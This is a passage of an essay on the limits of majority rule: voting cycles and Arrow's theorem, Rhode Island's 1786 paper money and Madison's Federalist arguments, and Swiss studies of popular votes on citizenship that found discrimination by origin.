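Suppose 51 of the farmers agree to vote together and split 5,100 dollars of public money equally, so that each gets 100 dollars and the other 49 farmers get nothing. The excluded 49 can offer two of the 51 200 dollars each to change sides. This new majority would have 4,700 dollars left for the 49, or about 96 dollars each. If the first coalition had split the money unequally, its two worst-paid members could be won over for even less.

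Every majority has the same weakness. However 51 farmers divide the money, the other 49, who get nothing, can win over two of them by offering larger shares and still keep some for themselves. A new majority can therefore always form to replace the current division. This gives the losers some protection, since they may be on the winning side next time. But the township still wastes money, because each new coalition can vote for its own repairs and make everyone pay for them.

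Condorcet discovered that this instability can arise with only three voters and three options, so it isn't peculiar to money or to large groups. Suppose three farmers, Ann, Ben and Cleo, can afford only one project and rank the options as follows.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | East road | North road | School |
| Ben | North road | School | East road |
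| Cleo | School | East road | North road |

Ann and Cleo prefer the east road to the north road, Ann and Ben prefer the north road to the school, and Ben and Cleo prefer the school to the east road. Whatever the township chooses, two of the three voters would rather have something else. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

If the township votes on two projects at a time, a chair who wants the school can start with a vote between the east road and the north road. The east road wins, then loses to the school. A chair who wants the east road can instead start with the north road against the school, which the north road wins before losing to the east road. Either chair can truthfully say that a majority supported the winner in the final vote.

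### Arrow, Riker and whether there is a popular will

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this is a problem for more than majority voting. His theorem concerns any method that turns individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, no method can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
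- It always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking, with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition except the one that rules out cycles. Other methods avoid cycles but break a different condition.

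The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that if the winner can depend on the voting method or the order of votes, there is no popular will for an election to reveal. He thought elections were still useful because they let people remove bad rulers, but he didn't think a winner could claim to speak for the people.

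Riker's conclusion doesn't show that there is no public good. If the school would save Cleo's children a long walk every day, while Ann and Ben barely care which project wins, the school would probably produce the most welfare even though a majority prefers the north road to it. Rankings leave out how much each person gains or loses. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that good collective decisions need more than rankings, such as evidence of these gains and losses. Arrow himself thought comparing one person's welfare with another's was meaningless, and anyone who agrees will find it much harder to reject Riker's conclusion on these grounds.

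How often cycles occur depends on how voters' preferences are distributed. If every ranking were equally likely, three voters choosing among three options would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. For a very large electorate the figure is just under 9%, and it rises as options are added. But real preferences aren't random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political theorist Gerry Mackie reexamined Riker's historical examples and argued that the evidence for cycles in them was poor and that harmful cycles are rare.

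The economist Duncan Black had already identified one condition that prevents them. If the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite, then the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Many political disputes may roughly fit this condition. Discussion might also help people see a question in terms of the same line. Experiments with deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue, are consistent with this.

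When the township divides money, each farmer judges a division by his own share, so there is no common scale on which all the farmers would place the possible divisions. Mackie may therefore be right about most disputes over policy while Buchanan and Tullock are right about dividing the road budget. There may be a stable majority for how much to spend on roads even when there is none for whose road to repair.

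A newer defence of majority rule is that it represents people well. According to the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, Mihir Bhattacharya and Nicolas Gravel show mathematically that the majority's preference is the one that most resembles the individual preferences behind it, much as an average or a median represents a set of numbers. That is a good reason to treat it as a summary of what people want, but it doesn't show that the majority's preference benefits them, because what they want may only be to save 1 dollar.

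### How selfish are real voters?

The loss in the township depends on farmers voting for their own road. Survey evidence from American elections suggests that many voters give less weight to their private interests than these farmers do. Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, studied individual voters in congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. Voters who had recently become worse off or lost a job were hardly more likely to turn against the party in power. Voters responded more to how they thought the national economy was doing and which party they trusted to manage it.

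*Sociotropic Politics* (Kinder and Kiewiet, 1981) calls this pattern "sociotropic" voting, as opposed to voting by one's own pocketbook. The result was surprising because people usually know more about their own finances than about the country's. By the time of the conference paper *From Partisan Policy to Income to Consumption to Utility to Votes*, it had become the consensus view of economic voting.

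Sociotropic voting isn't necessarily unselfish, though. A worker may care only about her own job and still judge the government by national unemployment, because the national figure is better evidence of the government's competence than her own luck is.

Another objection, a statistical one, is that the surveys are compatible with purely self-interested voting. If one worker loses his job because his factory burns down, and his neighbour wins a promotion in the same year, neither has much reason to credit or blame the government. Their votes may then show no connection with their finances even if both vote entirely for themselves. A government's effect on incomes may be fairly similar for most people in a given year, and so appear mainly in comparisons between years. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, used an unusual set of questions from the 1992 American election survey and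 concluded that voters care about both their own finances and the country's.

Congressional elections are also a weak test of the road model, because they rarely offer a voter a clear personal payment. The Swiss pension vote did, and retired people were about twice as likely as young people to vote yes. Self-interest probably has more influence when people know exactly what they stand to gain.

The size of the electorate may also matter. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, argue that large elections favour the option that voters regard as morally better. Voting for the fair option gives some people a small satisfaction even if it loses, whereas a selfish vote benefits them only if it changes the result. Suppose a voter would lose 100 dollars if the fair option won, but values the satisfaction of voting for it at 1 dollar. In a committee of nine whose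 other members are each equally likely to vote either way, she has a 27% chance of casting the deciding vote. A vote for the fair option then costs her 27 dollars on average, so she votes selfishly. If there are 100,001 voters instead of nine, her chance is about 0.25% and the expected cost falls to 25 cents, so she votes for the fair option.

Turnout can strengthen the effect. As the chance of deciding the election shrinks, people who would vote only to protect their own interests have less reason to vote, so those who vote on principle make up a larger share of the turnout. Feddersen and colleagues tested the theory in an experiment and report results consistent with it.

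This does little to help the township, because with only 100 voters, a farmer's chance of deciding a close vote is about 8%, and a selfish vote is still worth far more than the 1 dollar of satisfaction. People can trade votes most easily in legislatures and town meetings, where each vote is also most likely to decide the outcome.

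## Rhode Island's paper money and Madison's checks on majorities

In 1786 a party of farmers won control of Rhode Island's government and used it to change the terms on which people paid their debts. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution the following year, later used the state as his example of a place where majorities would oppress minorities if nothing outside it restrained them.

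The farmers had real grievances. *The Documentary History of the Ratification of the Constitution* (Kaminski, Schoenleber and colleagues, 2011) reports that the colony spent a little over £2,000 a year before the Revolution. Afterward, interest on the state's war debt alone came to more than £10,500 a year, and wealthy speculators had bought much of that debt. Many farmers had borrowed to buy land and feed the armies, then lost their market when the armies left. The state, the shopkeepers and private lenders all wanted gold or silver coin, which farmers could hardly get.

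A familiar remedy was for the state to print paper money and lend it to landowners, as colonial governments had often done successfully. Early in 1786, all but three of the state's 30 towns told their deputies to support the plan. But the lower house, which the merchants' party controlled, rejected it by 43 votes to 18. In April the farmers' Country party campaigned on a promise "To Relieve the Distressed" and won the governorship and the legislature.

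### What the majority did

In May the new legislature approved £100,000 in loans of paper money. A farmer with land worth £200 could borrow £100, pay £4 a year in interest for seven years, and then repay the loan in seven yearly instalments of about £14. The notes were legal tender, so a lender who refused them at face value could lose the debt altogether.

Merchants refused them anyway. In June the legislature set a fine of £100 for refusal, with half going to the informer, and a second conviction also took away the offender's vote. In August it sent these cases to special courts with no jury and no appeal. Governor John Collins told the legislators that "the public Good must be the Pole Star". He may well have meant it, but Rousseau had warned that a party pursuing its own interest would talk the same way.

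By the spring of 1787 the notes had fallen to a sixth of their face value, and by October 1789 to a fifteenth. Historians disagree about why. *Paper Money* (2023), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC), attributes the fall to a deliberate plan by the farmers' majority. The historian Patrick Conley, in a 1976 address, emphasises a propaganda campaign by merchants and creditors who wanted the notes to fail. Both could be right, since debtors gained from the fall and merchants could hasten it by refusing the notes. In New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina, merchants accepted paper money and it lost only a little of its value, so collapse wasn't inevitable.

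A debtor whose creditor refused the notes could leave them with a judge, who advertised the payment in a newspaper. If the creditor didn't collect within three months, he lost both the debt and the money. Kaminski and colleagues find that relatively few debtors used this procedure, though the threat of it persuaded many creditors to accept the notes.

The policy did more harm to the people who had lent to the state. The legislature paid off its debt in instalments of paper money, and levied taxes in the same paper to fund the next instalment. When the paper was worth a sixth of its face value, the owner of a £100 state note received the equivalent of about £17 in coin. A speculator who had bought the note for £15 would still have made a small profit, while a soldier who had kept his since the war would have lost about £83. Owners who missed the deadline for an instalment got nothing for that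 part of their claim.

By May 1789 the state had paid or cancelled its whole debt. The legislature ended the notes' status as legal tender that autumn, after the majority had finished using it, and conceded that continuing it would cause "the highest Injustice".

### The butcher and the judges

John Weeden, a butcher in Newport, refused paper money from a customer, John Trevett, who complained to the chief justice. The state's highest court heard *Trevett v. Weeden* in September 1786. Weeden's lawyer, James Varnum, argued that the penalty law had expired through bad drafting, that it created courts that the highest court couldn't supervise, and that it violated the right to a jury trial. Since the legislature took its power from the constitution, he said, judges had to treat a law that violated the constitution as void.

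The court dismissed the complaint because it lacked jurisdiction. Conley describes the decision as unanimous, while Kaminski and colleagues count four of the five judges in favor. Many accounts, including the Newman Numismatic Portal's *Early Paper Money of America*, wrongly report that the court struck down the act. Conley traces the mistake to the legislature, which summoned the judges to explain why they had declared the act void. Levy, in *Trevett v. Weeden (Rhode Island, 1786)*, agrees that they never declared it void, although he thinks their reading left it inoperative.

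Some legislators wanted to dismiss the judges at once. The attorney general advised that this required a charge and a trial, so the legislature waited until the judges' terms ended in May 1787 and declined to re-elect four of the five. Judges can't restrain a majority for long if they need its approval every year. The legislature had repealed the penalties the previous December, but the paper money programme continued. Varnum's argument reached a wider audience than the court's decision. Philadelphia newspapers advertised his pamphlet, *The case, Trevett against Weeden* (1787), as delegates arrived to write the federal Constitution.

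The Country party's own supporters also restrained it. In October 1786 its leaders proposed that everyone swear an oath to support the paper money. Freemen who refused would lose the vote, and lawyers who refused would lose their right to practise. The legislature asked the 30 towns to approve the proposal, and only three did. Many voters who wanted debt relief evidently didn't want to silence the people who opposed it.

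### Madison's argument in Federalist 10

Madison drew a general lesson from such episodes in *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of a series of newspaper essays in favour of the new Constitution. He defines a faction as a number of citizens, "whether amounting to a majority or minority of the whole", who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other citizens' rights or with the community's lasting interests. A majority that shares an interest is therefore not necessarily a faction. The definition works only if rights and the public good exist apart from the vote, and a strict proceduralist would deny that they do.

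Madison thinks abolishing liberty to prevent faction would be worse than faction itself. A government also cannot give everyone the same opinions and interests. People reason imperfectly, and their self-love colours their opinions. They also differ in their abilities, so they acquire different amounts and kinds of property. Madison considers these differences in property the most common and durable source of faction, since creditors and debtors, for example, will always want different laws.

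Legislators can't settle these disputes impartially, because they belong to the groups concerned. Madison observes that nobody may judge his own case in court, yet when a legislature votes on private debts, creditors and debtors are both judges and parties. He expects the larger group to win, and he doesn't rely on wise statesmen to correct this, because they won't always be in office.

The remaining option is to control the effects of faction. Madison argues that the majority can vote down a minority faction, which may obstruct the government or cause disorder but can't turn its aims into law. He is too confident, since Leoni's ten voters, who bought themselves a majority, show how a minority can get its way within the rules. A majority faction doesn't need to buy support, and the rules of popular government let it sacrifice other people's rights to its own interest. Madison doubts that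 morality or religion will restrain it, since both lose their force as more people act together.

Madison proposes two remedies, representation and a large republic. Elected representatives may see the country's interest more clearly than the people would if they met to decide for themselves, but they may also be schemers who win votes and then betray the voters. Madison thinks a large republic is more likely to elect good representatives. If one citizen in a hundred would make a good representative, a republic of 10,000 people with 50 seats has 100 good candidates, or two for each seat, while a republic of a million with 200 seats has 10,000, or 50 for each seat. Candidates in large districts also find it harder to win by bribery and similar tricks. But Madison admits that a representative with too many voters will know too little about their local circumstances.

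Madison puts more weight on the variety of interests in a large country. If three states have 100 voters each, of whom 70, 40 and 35 are debtors, the debtors can pass any law they like in the first state, but in a union of all three they have only 145 of the 300 votes. He adds that even where most people share an unjust aim, distance and mutual distrust will make it hard for them to act together. Distance is a much weaker obstacle now than it was in 1787.

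The result depends on how the interest is distributed. If the three states have 70, 55 and 40 debtors, the 165 debtors are a majority of the union and can impose their law even on the state where creditors would have won by 60 to 40. The political scientist Robert Dahl made this objection in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), arguing, according to reading notes on adambrown.info, that a large country doesn't necessarily prevent a stable majority from forming. History gives Dahl some support. Madison expected "a rage for paper money" to be less likely to spread through a whole union than through one of its members, but seven of the thirteen state legislatures issued paper money in the mid-1780s. They didn't all want the same kind, though, and a national legislature would have had to agree on one plan.

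### Divided powers in Federalist 51

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written, Madison adds checks inside the government. He considers elections the main control on rulers but thinks experience shows the need for others. Each branch should have the means to resist the rest, and its members should have personal reasons to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Because the legislature is the strongest branch, he would divide it into two chambers that voters choose in different ways. The federal system also divides power between the national government and the states.

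Rhode Island already had two chambers, a governor and a court, but this division did little to check the majority. Voters chose the governor and both chambers at the same town meetings, so the Country party won all three in one election, and the legislature chose the judges. Maryland's senate, by contrast, blocked an issue of paper money. The people it disappointed included rich speculators who had bought estates confiscated from loyalists and hoped to pay for them in depreciated notes.

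Madison predicted that if Rhode Island were left to itself, its factions would oppress one another until they called for a ruler independent of the people. The state came close to testing this when it stayed outside the new federal government for more than a year, until May 1790, and nobody had to install such a ruler. The legislature ended the paper money's status as legal tender before the state joined. But by then the debt was gone and the federal government was putting economic pressure on the state to join, so that decision is weak evidence that the majority would have restrained itself.

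### Were the creditors a faction too?

Madison's essays give more attention to the farmers' interest than to the creditors'. The historian Woody Holton examines the creditors' interest in an article on the History Cooperative's website. Between 1781 and 1790, he writes, Americans paid taxes that averaged three or four times those of the colonial era. In the mid-1780s most states set aside at least two-thirds of their tax revenue for people who held war bonds. Thousands of petitioners and essayists wanted the states to redeem speculators' bonds at roughly the price the speculators had paid, rather than at face value. Holton's book on the subject also criticizes some famous people, and The Nation's review of it describes Abigail Adams as an avid speculator.

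The bondholders could also be a faction by Madison's definition, because they were a minority who wanted the rest of the community to pay them in full, in coin it didn't have. Kaminski and colleagues judge that Rhode Island's policy kept the gap between speculators and farmers from widening and eased hostilities that led to violence in other states. In Massachusetts, farmers took up arms to close the courts that were foreclosing on them.

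Opponents of relief also argued that it would hurt borrowers. Nobody would lend to Americans, they said, if legislatures might later let borrowers repay in worthless paper, so even honest farmers would find it harder to borrow. Holton takes this argument seriously and notes that thousands of people who were neither creditors nor bondholders welcomed the Constitution's ban on relief. The economy grew quickly in the 1790s, which seemed to prove the opponents right. But the farmers' supporters had predicted that lower taxes and more money would end the slump too, and no state offers a clean comparison of the two policies.

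Relief from the war taxes seems to have served many people besides those who voted for it, while the fines and the courts without juries seem to have served only the majority. Cutting private debts to a fifteenth of their value is harder to defend than lower taxes or payment by instalments, which would have eased the same distress at less cost to lenders.

### Dahl's objections

This dispute illustrates Dahl's complaint that Madison leaves "tyranny" undefined. In the text on Perlego, Dahl reconstructs the implied definition as "every severe deprivation of a natural right". Applying it requires a list of natural rights and someone to decide which deprivations are severe. A Newport merchant would have counted being repaid in paper money as one, and a farmer would have counted losing his land because he had no coin. Almost any law is tyranny to someone if each person decides for himself, but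 if the majority decides, it will never judge its own laws tyrannical.

Dahl also doubts that checks protect the people who most need protection. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a summary of the book, reports his view that the minorities who benefit are too often the rich and powerful. His evidence includes the US Supreme Court's record up to the 1950s, most famously the Dred Scott case of 1857, in which the court denied that Black Americans could be citizens and protected slaveholders against Congress. A veto is most useful to people who already have what they want and have the lawyers and allies to defend it. Maryland's senate is a counterexample, since it frustrated wealthy men, but one case doesn't show how checks usually work.

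*Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter on Dahl's book, argues that his ideal, in which competing groups keep anyone from holding unchecked power, rests on the same moral aim as the Madisonian system he rejects.

### The fairness of a bare majority

Plain majority rule also has arguments in its favor, and the most precise is May's theorem, which derives the rule from four conditions. Suppose 100 people choose between X and Y. If the rule treats voters alike, only the number on each side can matter. If it treats the options alike, a 50-50 split must be a tie, because any reason for choosing X would apply equally to Y. If one person then switches from Y to X, the rule must make X the winner at 51 to 49, and further switches to X can't undo that. Since the rule must also give a result for every pattern of votes, only majority rule remains.

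Fairness to options matters because people support each one. The two-thirds rule that Downs criticised, for example, favours people who want things to stay as they are.

Waldron gives a moral reason to care about this. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people disagree in good faith about justice, including which rights people have. He thinks majority voting respects them because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible without letting it outweigh anyone else's. Leaving the question to judges doesn't end the disagreement, he argues, because judges also disagree and decide by voting among themselves.

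Madison could answer that debtors who vote to cancel their debts aren't offering a view about justice, and Waldron's argument is weaker where that is true. Waldron's argument also limits majorities, because a majority that claims authority from everyone's equal vote can't consistently take the vote away from people who refuse its money. On this argument, the paper loans were legitimate even if unwise, but disenfranchising repeat offenders was illegitimate. The electorate was also less equal than the argument requires. Women couldn't vote, and by one estimate a quarter of the colony's white men failed the property qualification.

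### What a two-thirds rule prevents and preserves

Suppose a state of 60 farmers and 40 creditors considers two proposals. One would issue notes that reduce existing debts. The other would abolish a yearly tax of £20 on each farmer, which funds a £25 payment to each creditor and £200 in collection costs.

| Proposal | Each of 60 farmers | Each of 40 creditors | Whole state | Simple majority | Two-thirds rule |
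|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the notes | +£10 | −£20 | −£200 | Passes | Fails |
| Abolish the tax | +£20 | −£25 | +£200 | Passes | Fails |

Both votes are 60 to 40. The two-thirds rule blocks the harmful notes, but it also blocks the repeal of the harmful tax. Over ten such votes, the rule would leave the state £800 better off if seven were on harmful proposals and three on useful repeals, and £800 worse off if those numbers were reversed. Which mix is more realistic depends on how good the existing laws are and who wrote them. Thresholds that require opposed groups to agree, like the one Community Notes uses to decide which fact-checks appear on X, also risk blocking good proposals along with bad ones.

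The Constitution's framers banned the states from issuing paper money. This was a very strong check because lifting the ban would take a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve. The states partly evaded the ban by chartering banks that issued their own notes.

Rhode Island had itself used a veto to preserve the existing way of funding Congress. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, any amendment needed the consent of every state. In 1781 Congress proposed a 5% import duty to pay the war debt, and Rhode Island alone refused, which defeated it. Congress had to keep asking the states for money, which they raised partly by taxing farmers who had no coin.

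## Swiss votes on citizenship before and after rejections needed reasons

Nobody can measure what Madison's checks would have changed in Rhode Island, because the state never made the same decisions both with and without them. Swiss municipalities provide something close to that comparison. Until the early 2000s, local voters in most of them decided immigrants' citizenship applications. Court rulings then led about 600 municipalities to hand these decisions to elected councils, which had to give reasons for rejections.

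An immigrant normally needed 12 years' residence to apply for Swiss citizenship. Federal and cantonal authorities checked the applicant's background, and municipal officials held an interview about language, integration and finances. The municipality then voted, usually three to five years after the application. The political scientists Hainmueller and Hangartner report in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) that 79% of municipalities in the early 1990s left this vote to their citizens, 20% to an elected council and 1% to an appointed commission. Citizens usually voted by raising their hands at an assembly, but a small number of municipalities held secret ballots and sent voters leaflets describing each applicant.

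### Why a secret ballot can't give reasons

On 12 March 2000 the voters of Emmen, a suburb of Lucerne, decided 23 citizenship applications by secret ballot. They accepted all four from Italians and rejected all 16 from people from the former Yugoslavia. They also rejected a Turkish family, a Polish-Dutch family and a Hungarian. Some of those rejected appealed, but the cantonal government dismissed their case. It held that citizens' freedom to vote as they wished should prevail unless someone could prove discrimination beyond all doubt.

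Switzerland's highest court, the Bundesgericht, overturned that decision on 9 July 2003. The rejected Yugoslav applicants had little in common except their origin: they included families and single people with very different jobs and incomes, and some were born in Switzerland. The court concluded that voters had turned the appellants down because of their origin. It also held that citizens who vote on an application are performing a state task, so the constitution's ban on discrimination binds them as it binds officials. The freedom to vote protects citizens' right to express their will, but it doesn't entitle them to an unlawful result.

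On the same day, the Bundesgericht decided a second case. The Zurich branch of the Swiss People's Party, the country's main right-wing party, wanted the city's voters to decide on foreign-born applicants at the ballot box. The city parliament had declared the proposal invalid, and the court agreed. Lawyers had long treated naturalization as a political favour, like a pardon, which an authority could refuse without explanation. The court accepted that nobody had a right to citizenship, but held that applicants had a right to a decision that was neither arbitrary nor discriminatory, and that a rejection therefore needed reasons. Having to write down reasons makes the people deciding examine their motives. Without written reasons, a rejected applicant can't appeal properly, and a court can't tell whether the decision rested on origin.

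Thousands of voters may reject the same applicant from different motives, and the vote count doesn't record them. The court considered two possible solutions. An official could write the reasons after the vote, but he would be guessing, and reasons written afterwards could not have made any voter reconsider. Alternatively, the leaflets could omit anything that might invite discrimination, such as the applicant's origin, language, income and even name, but the court doubted that anyone could vote sensibly on the remaining information.

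Zeller (2003) reports in *Kein rechtsfreier Raum bei Einbürgerungen* that the court objected to popular votes on the legal status of individuals when the procedure can't protect their rights, but not to referendums on laws and other matters that potentially affect all citizens alike. Rousseau similarly thought the general will could make laws for everyone but went wrong when it judged a particular person.

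Assemblies tried to keep voting by treating any objections raised at the meeting as the reasons for a rejection. In May 2004 the Federal Supreme Court ruled on provisional rules for such votes in the canton of Schwyz, and made clear that it would tolerate this practice only temporarily. In 2005 Bern, Vaud and Zurich passed laws that gave citizenship decisions to municipal councils.

### What swayed the voters

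The secret ballots left an unusually good record of how people vote in private. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, collected the leaflets and results for 2,429 applications in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. On average, 37% of voters voted no, and voters rejected 24% of the applications. Because the researchers had the same leaflets as the voters, they could compare applicants whose descriptions differed in only one trait.

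| Applicant's trait | Change in the share of "no" votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia* | +14.6 |
| From Turkey* | +13.3 |
| From central or eastern Europe* | +6.2 |
| Has been unemployed | +5.6 |
| Native of Switzerland | −2.1 |
| Ten more years in Switzerland | −1.7 |
| Highly skilled rather than low-skilled job | −2.6 |
| "Indistinguishable" from a Swiss person | −3.1 |
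| Excellent rather than sufficient language skills | −1.1 (not statistically significant) |

*Compared with applicants from the richer countries of northern and western Europe.

Applicants' origin mattered far more than anything they could do to improve their chances, and even perfect Swiss German gave no clear advantage. The penalties for Yugoslav and Turkish applicants were about the same in large and small municipalities. Gossip should matter less in a large town, so anything voters may have known about an applicant beyond what was in the leaflet probably doesn't explain these penalties.

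Majority rule magnified these differences. If an applicant would otherwise face 37% "no" votes, an extra 15 points brings the total to 52%, and the applicant is rejected instead of comfortably accepted. Applicants from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey were about 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from northern and western Europe.

A voter could penalise origin without disliking anyone. If she cares only about whether applicants are well integrated but doesn't fully trust the leaflet, she may rely on her beliefs about the applicant's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. If many voters do this, further evidence of integration should help applicants from the distrusted groups most. A highly skilled job did cut the "no" vote by about 5 points for Yugoslav and Turkish applicants, while it made no difference for northern and western Europeans.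 But highly skilled Yugoslavs and Turks still faced a penalty of 7 or 8 points.

Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate from this that statistical discrimination explains at least 40% of the origin penalty, and attribute about 60% to dislike of particular groups. The penalty was 20 to 30 points in the municipalities that had voted most heavily against immigration in a 1982 referendum, compared with 3 to 10 in the least hostile ones. The split is rough, because a skilled job doesn't settle every doubt about integration. Still, it suggests that voters were partly judging integration and partly expressing preferences about neighbours. Their judgments were also legally discriminatory, since voters held a group's reputation against an individual. And because many voters shared the same prejudice, more voters wouldn't have cancelled it out, for the reason Condorcet gave.

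### What changed when councils decided

For the 2019 study, Hainmueller and Hangartner followed about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. They compared each municipality's naturalization rate before and after it switched from letting citizens decide to letting an elected council decide, and adjusted for nationwide changes in each year. When citizens decided, municipalities naturalized about 2% of eligible foreigners a year. Switching to a council raised that rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60% (margin of error 44% to 79%). They estimate that the switches led about 12,000 more people to become Swiss over five years.

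Simply comparing places with and without popular votes can't show this, because a town that prefers popular votes may also differ in its attitude to immigrants. Here the municipalities didn't choose when to switch. One municipal secretary said "this change was forced upon us from above". Applicants whose cases came up just after the switch had applied years earlier, so they couldn't have planned for it. Two similar people in the same town could face different decision-makers because one had applied a few months later.

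The researchers also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. In the five years before the switch, naturalization rates in the municipalities that were about to change did not depart significantly from the trend elsewhere. The switch also didn't affect naturalization rates under the simpler procedure for people married to Swiss citizens, which a federal office decides without the municipality. If a local change in mood or in the immigrant population had caused the rise, those rates would probably have risen too.

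Hainmueller and Hangartner estimate the increase at about 50% in the first year and more than 100% in the following years. The later figures are a slightly less reliable measure of how the deciders behaved, since by the third year some immigrants may have applied because they had heard that their chances had improved.

Applicants from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey, whom voters had treated worst, gained most, while southern Europeans gained little or nothing. The switch had a large effect where the Swiss People's Party had many voters and almost none where it had few. Approving more people isn't good in itself, since a council afraid of appeals might also approve applicants who don't meet the legal criteria. But this pattern is what one would expect if councils were mostly approving qualified applicants whom voters would have rejected for their origin.

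### Elected deciders, reasons and courts

The switch replaced voters with politicians, required the politicians to justify each rejection, and let a court examine the justification if the applicant appealed. Hainmueller and Hangartner think the last two changes account for most of the effect. They argue that councillors may be just as prejudiced as the people who elect them but can't act on it as easily.

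They reject the idea that councillors simply knew more, because voters had leaflets or could question applicants at the assembly. They also doubt that councillors were more tolerant, since the Swiss People's Party's share of council seats closely tracked its share of the local vote. They add that if councillors were more tolerant by a fixed amount, the switch should have helped all groups about equally. But the difference in tolerance may not have been fixed. If councillors didn't share their voters' dislike of Yugoslavs, the switch would help Yugoslavs most and make the biggest difference in the most hostile towns. Party shares are also only a rough guide to what individual councillors think.

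The evidence from appeals is harder to explain by tolerance. In the cantons of Bern and Zurich between 2004 and 2010, councils' naturalization rates were about 40% higher after a year with many successful appeals than after a year with few. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, so councillors seem to have responded to the risk of losing in court and not just to being challenged. Successful appeals had no clear effect where citizens still voted. But this contrast is uncertain because it rests on only 35 municipalities, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for councils.

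Municipal secretaries gave a similar account. Of the 37 who offered an explanation for the rise, 25 said the council's duty to justify a rejection played a major role. One said that politicians "cannot vote against Yugoslavian applicants on principle".

This explanation is complicated by the study's finding that naturalization rates didn't rise unusually around the time of the rulings in municipalities that didn't switch, although the rulings required reasons for every rejection. Some of these municipalities had always left the decision to elected councils. If the duty to give reasons had a large effect, their rates might have risen too, unless they already justified their rejections or rarely made unfair ones. Some authorities certainly had no such duty before 2003, since the Bundesgericht notes that the canton of Zurich's rules let them reject foreign-born applicants without reasons. The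 study therefore gives strong evidence for the combined effect of elected deciders, reasons and review, but weaker evidence about how much each contributed.

It is clearer that voting in the open was not enough. Most of the municipalities that switched had decided by a show of hands, in front of neighbours and often the applicant. Yet the switch raised naturalization rates by 72% in places that had voted at assemblies, close to the 80% in places that had voted by ballot. John Stuart Mill hoped that voters who had to show their choice would think about how to defend it, but a raised hand doesn't require a defence. If most of the room dislikes Yugoslavs, an open vote may even put pressure on the people who don't. The court has since treated an assembly that rejects an applicant without any discussion, against the council's advice, much like a secret ballot, because in both cases there is no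 stated reason for it to examine.

### What voters said about discrimination

In a 2008 poll cited in Hainmueller and Hangartner's earlier study, 88% of Swiss voters agreed that naturalization should not discriminate by country of origin. Yet origin had mattered more than any other applicant trait in the secret ballots.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The poll covered the whole country, some years after the last of these ballots. Also, the other 12% of voters could have created a penalty of 12 points by themselves, not far below the average of about 15, if they had always voted against applicants from the former Yugoslavia and always for similar Germans. But they were unlikely to be so consistent, and a group of that size couldn't explain penalties of 20 or 30 points in the most hostile towns. A good number of people who accepted the principle probably still voted against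 it.

Some voters may have told the pollster what sounded respectable, and others may not have noticed any conflict between their answers and their votes. A voter who doubted that a Turkish applicant was integrated could believe she was judging that person alone, and she never had to consider whether she would have doubted a German in the same way. The poll was about a rule for everyone, but people voted on one applicant at a time. Similarly, Buchanan and Tullock's farmers might all have accepted one standard for every road and still voted for their own when each road was decided separately. A council that must give reasons has to apply the general rule to each applicant, because it cannot give "he is from Kosovo" as its reason for a rejection.

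### Do voters have the right to choose who joins them?

The economist John Matsusaka wrote in 2005 that there was no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermines minority rights more regularly than legislatures do. He pointed out that legislatures passed almost all the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Hainmueller and Hangartner quote this passage and offer their study as the missing evidence, since it compares voters and politicians facing the same decision.

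They do answer his claim about evidence, at least for naturalization in Switzerland. But his examples still show that electing the people who decide isn't enough to protect anyone. A Swiss council must give reasons to each applicant it rejects, while a legislature that passes a general law doesn't have to explain itself to each person it harms. Courts can fail too. The US Supreme Court upheld segregated railway carriages in 1896 and the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in 1944. The Swiss result supports using councils that must justify their decisions to a court willing to enforce a ban on discrimination. It doesn't show that representatives in general treat minorities better than voters do.

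Defenders of the popular vote argued instead that a community may choose its own members without giving reasons. In March 2004, three Swiss People's Party politicians in the canton of Zurich (Walliser, Hess and Meyer) proposed in *Änderung Kantonsverfassung (Einbürgerungen)* that each municipality's voters should choose who grants citizenship, and that the decision should be final and need no reasons. Support for keeping popular votes extended well beyond one party. According to a Swiss Parliament committee report, 31 members of the upper house co-signed a more moderate proposal to allow votes at assemblies or the ballot box and to let the Federal Court examine only whether the procedure had respected constitutional guarantees.

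This argument has some merit, because citizenship gives a person a share in governing everyone else, so existing members have a real interest in who receives it. They can protect that interest by setting criteria for all applicants, such as how long people must live in the country or how well they must speak the language. Applying different criteria to people from different places is harder to justify once the law has forbidden it. The usual arguments for majority rule are also weaker here. Waldron's argument depends on everyone's view counting equally, but the applicant, who may have lived in the town for decades, has no vote on the decision that affects him most.

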